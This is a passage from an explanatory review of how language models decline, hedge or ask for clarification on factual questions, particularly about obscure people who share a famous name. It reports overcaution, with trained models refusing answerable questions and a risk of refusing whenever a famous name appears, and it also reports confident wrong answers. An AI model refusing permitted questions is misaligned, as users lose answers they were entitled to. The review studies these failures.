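*DeclineCraft* (2026), a test with retrieved documents, suggests that some of these gains don't carry over to new settings. The 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1* (2026) correctly declined 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined at the same rate but attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

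Another model trained to abstain, Trust-Align 3B, declined 395 answerable questions. Other models got 65.7% of those right, compared with 68.5% of all the answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average. The models trained to abstain were handling tasks their training hadn't prepared them for, as any chatbot does when a user asks about a stranger.

Results on rare subjects are scarcer. *It's All Training* reports on 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles its training recipe deliberately left out. The model declined to write about 66.8% of them. When it did write, 61.7% of the claims that the checker could verify or refute were correct. These subjects are not all people, and they are hardly obscure by ordinary standards, since they have long, well-edited articles. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares TruthRL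 with a simpler approach that trains only for accuracy and then withholds answers that score below an adjustable threshold. The comparison includes PopQA, which has many little-known subjects.

### Why a famous namesake gets past the threshold

Suppose 97% of the people who ask when Odile Tarnbrook was born mean the cellist. A model that has learned the cellist's birth year then has about a 97% chance of being right if it answers "1931". If a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering "1931" scores 0.97 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.88 points on average. The penalty would have to exceed 32 points before declining scored better. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give the cellist's birth year to the 3% of users who meant someone else.

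Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their definition of an error doesn't cover mistakes that depend on something outside the prompt, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user asked about phones but meant landlines.

If the user writes "the soil chemist Odile Tarnbrook", the question has one right answer, so a penalty for wrong answers can discourage the model from describing the cellist instead. Suppose a test has 97 questions about the cellist and three about the chemist, whom the model has no facts about. One version of the model always answers about the cellist, and another declines the three questions about the chemist. Ordinary grading gives both 97 points. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first version gets 88 and the second gets 97. This works only if the test includes questions about people like the chemist.

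How researchers label the training questions also matters. R-Tuning's standard method compares the model's reply with the correct answer, so a question about the chemist goes into the uncertain set if the model gives the cellist's birth year. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which asks each question ten times and puts the half with the most varied answers into the uncertain set. It generally gave better results, but if the model gave the cellist's birth year every time, the question would be labelled "I am sure", and training would teach the model to express confidence about a question it gets wrong.

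Even correct labels may not be enough if few of them involve shared names. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar. But a question about the chemist contains a name that is familiar because of the cellist. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names also suppressed the default refusal. Training a model to decline questions about unknown names could therefore fail to reduce substitutions, and a test using only unknown names would not reveal the problem.

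A training set for namesakes would need at least the following kinds of question.

| Question | Desired reply |
|---|---|
| The cellist Odile Tarnbrook | Her facts |
| The soil chemist, if the model has learned about her | Her facts |
| The soil chemist, if it hasn't | "I don't know of a soil chemist with that name" |
| A glaciologist Odile Tarnbrook, who doesn't exist | The same kind of reply |
| An obscure person with a unique name | An answer or an admission, depending on what the model has learned |
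| An invented name that nobody has | "I don't know" |
| "Odile Tarnbrook" alone | A question, or a short entry for each woman |

Training questions that the model should answer are as important as those it should decline, hedge on or ask to clarify. If the target answer to every question about a lesser-known namesake were "I don't know", the model could learn to decline whenever a famous name appears with an unexpected profession. It would then refuse to discuss the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, even though it can answer questions about him accurately. The final test should use names that don't appear in the training questions, so that the model can't succeed by memorising which names are ambiguous.

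No published study appears to have trained a model to abstain on such a set. Some studies cover the invented names. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of questions that differ only in the name, with a real person, place or work in one and a fictional one of the same type in the other. *HalluLens* (2025) includes questions about invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses, events and products. A model can pass both tests by detecting that a name is unfamiliar, but this doesn't help when an obscure person shares a famous name.

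*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of a recent open model prepare abstention data. They generate factual questions from documents, review which questions should keep their answers, sample four replies to each, and keep both valid answers and valid refusals. The same pipeline could cover shared names if developers added them to the source questions.

### Where current models stand

Tests of abstention measure how many questions a model can answer correctly and how often it declines the ones it can't. One ability can improve while the other gets worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including underspecified ones and ones with unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average. Developers have since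 replaced all of those models.

More recent scores come from the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which covers factual questions in economically important fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Only three leading models had an index above zero when the test launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, lists the best models of late 2026 in *All evaluations* as Gemini 4 Carbon (54), Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).

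Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. The table compares it with the two most accurate models at the launch.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

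Fable 5.1 made about half as many errors as GPT-5, mainly because it had learned more facts. When it lacked the answer, it still gave a wrong one roughly two times in three. That matters for obscure people because a model is least likely to have learned facts about them.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the same list. Gemini 4 Argon later had the lowest rate but wasn't among the top three on the index.

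Developers sometimes separate the two abilities as well in the system cards they publish with new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't appear among Artificial Analysis' leaders, perhaps because the list predates them. None of these scores covers only questions about people who share a name, so a high index score is weak evidence that a model will avoid substituting one for another.

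### Hedging

A model can also answer and express doubt instead of declining. This is useful only if it expresses more doubt about answers that are more often wrong. The main version of R-Tuning trains for this by keeping the correct answer to every training question and adding "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the pretrained model had got the question right.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues ranked the trained model's answers by confidence and scored how well the ranking placed correct answers above wrong ones, with 100 as the best score. LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 in new domains, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. In domains it had trained on, the two scores were nearly the same (94.4 and 94.0). The smaller LLaMA-7B did worse in new domains than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1.

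Training a model to express doubt also worked better than repeated sampling. With the automatically labelled training data, LLaMA-13B scored 80.9 in new domains, while asking an ordinary fine-tuned model ten times and counting agreement scored 69.1. Part of the difference comes from the first model's more accurate answers. The ranking used both the probability of the answer and the probability of "sure", so the words "sure" and "unsure" alone may track errors less well. A model that outputs only those two words can't show whether its answer has a 55% or a 90% chance of being correct.

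In longer texts, a model can express doubt by giving less detail. Kang and colleagues asked a model for the premise of *Sam and Friends*. After ordinary fine-tuning, it invented a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. After reinforcement learning, it said only that the work was a series of short films featuring puppets. The researchers marked "short films" as false, but this reply made far fewer claims that could be wrong.

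A disclaimer doesn't guarantee that the rest of a reply is sound. *It's All Training* describes replies that contained both made-up claims and a stray disclaimer. For *PhantomBench* (2026), researchers read 64 replies in which models had declined to describe a nonexistent concept. In 23 of them, the model then made specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those replies contained false information. A program that checks only for phrases like "I'm not sure" would count such replies as successes.

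Hedging works even less well for mistaken identity. If a model confuses the soil chemist Odile Tarnbrook, born in 1974, with a namesake, it might write that she "may have been born in 1931". Because the hedge covers only the year, a reader would reasonably assume that the model has the right woman and that 1931 is close, perhaps within a year or two.

Hedging each detail can mislead readers even when the stated doubt is accurate. Suppose a model is 70% sure that it has the right person and writes ten facts about her, each with "probably". If the facts are correct for the person it chose and the namesakes have nothing in common, each fact has a 70% chance of being true of the person the user meant, but either all ten are true of her or none is. A reader might instead expect about seven to be right. One sentence about the identity would be more informative than ten hedges, such as "These facts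 are about a cellist, and I'm not sure she is the person you mean."

A vaguer answer can be correct and still hide the fact that two people share a name. "Odile Tarnbrook was born in the twentieth century", for example, is true of both women. Hedging also does little to protect anyone when the detail is an accusation. If an overview had stated that Ashley MacIsaac "may have been" convicted of sexual assault, the concert organisers would still have had a reason to worry.

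### Asking which person the user means

When a user gives only a name, a model can ask which person the user means, but by default models rarely do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. One of their categories covers questions about a name that several people share, such as "Who is Ben Stone?" Models from the Claude family asked for clarification most often, but did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when the prompt included retrieved passages.

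When asked directly, the same models could often recognise that a question was ambiguous. Most correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so their judgement was less reliable than that range suggests. Su and Cardie argue that training rewards models for answering, so they learn not to mention ambiguity. They tested older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

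Newer models still answer before asking what the user means. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind and revealed it only if the model asked or guessed wrong. They turned 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA into 3,649 conversations, one for each possible meaning. Claude completed 30.5% of them without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and GPT-5.4 completed 31.8%. Both did about as well as a model that ignored the user's intention and always answered one valid meaning of each question correctly, which would succeed in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations, or 31.3%.

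Telling GPT-5.4 to ask when a question was ambiguous caused other problems. The right column shows a more detailed prompt, which the researchers had refined using records of earlier conversations.

| Average per conversation | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
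| Conversations with none of these | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The instruction prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of the conversations. The refined prompt was a better compromise, though it was developed partly on conversations from the same sets of questions as the test. The test also gives every meaning equal weight. Real users mostly mean the famous person, so guessing would mislead them less often than these figures suggest, and those misled would mostly be the few who mean somebody else.

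That imbalance has led researchers to leave out the hardest cases. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of when models ask for clarification, excludes names with one overwhelmingly dominant meaning because asking would be unnatural. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) instructs an ambiguity detector to treat a shared name as ambiguous only if it refers to two or more well-known entities. Under either rule, "Odile Tarnbrook" would not count as ambiguous, so a model could score perfectly without ever mentioning the chemist.

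Few people who ask about Michael Jordan want to confirm that they mean the basketball player. If 97% of users mean the famous person, asking everyone helps only 3% of them and bothers the rest. Instead, a model asked about a famous cellist can answer about the cellist and add, "There is also a soil chemist of the same name, born in 1974." Most users then have one extra sentence to read, and the others learn that they need to be more specific.

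*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) describes training data with three kinds of reply, depending on the number of candidates. For two or three, the reply includes a short description or answer for each. For about four to eight, it lists only the names, and for more than that, it asks an open question. The two Tarnbrooks and the two Dick Hanleys would each get a short entry. For "John Smith", the model would ask what kind of person the user has in mind. When candidates share a full name, a list of names alone would be useless, so even a longer list needs a profession or birth year beside each entry.

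Models don't always ask a useful question. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) trained models to request clarification and found that some requests didn't specify what was ambiguous. One read, "I'm not sure about your question, could you provide some more information." A user who doesn't know that the cellist exists can't tell from this that giving a profession would help. Asking "Do you mean the cellist or the soil chemist?" solves this by naming the alternatives.

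Listing the candidates works best when they are in the prompt, as they were in AmbigDocs. *A Small Model Asks Better* also takes its candidates from retrieved documents and the earlier conversation. A model that answers closed-book and has never encountered the chemist can at most make clear whom it is describing: "The only Odile Tarnbrook I know of was a cellist, born in 1931."
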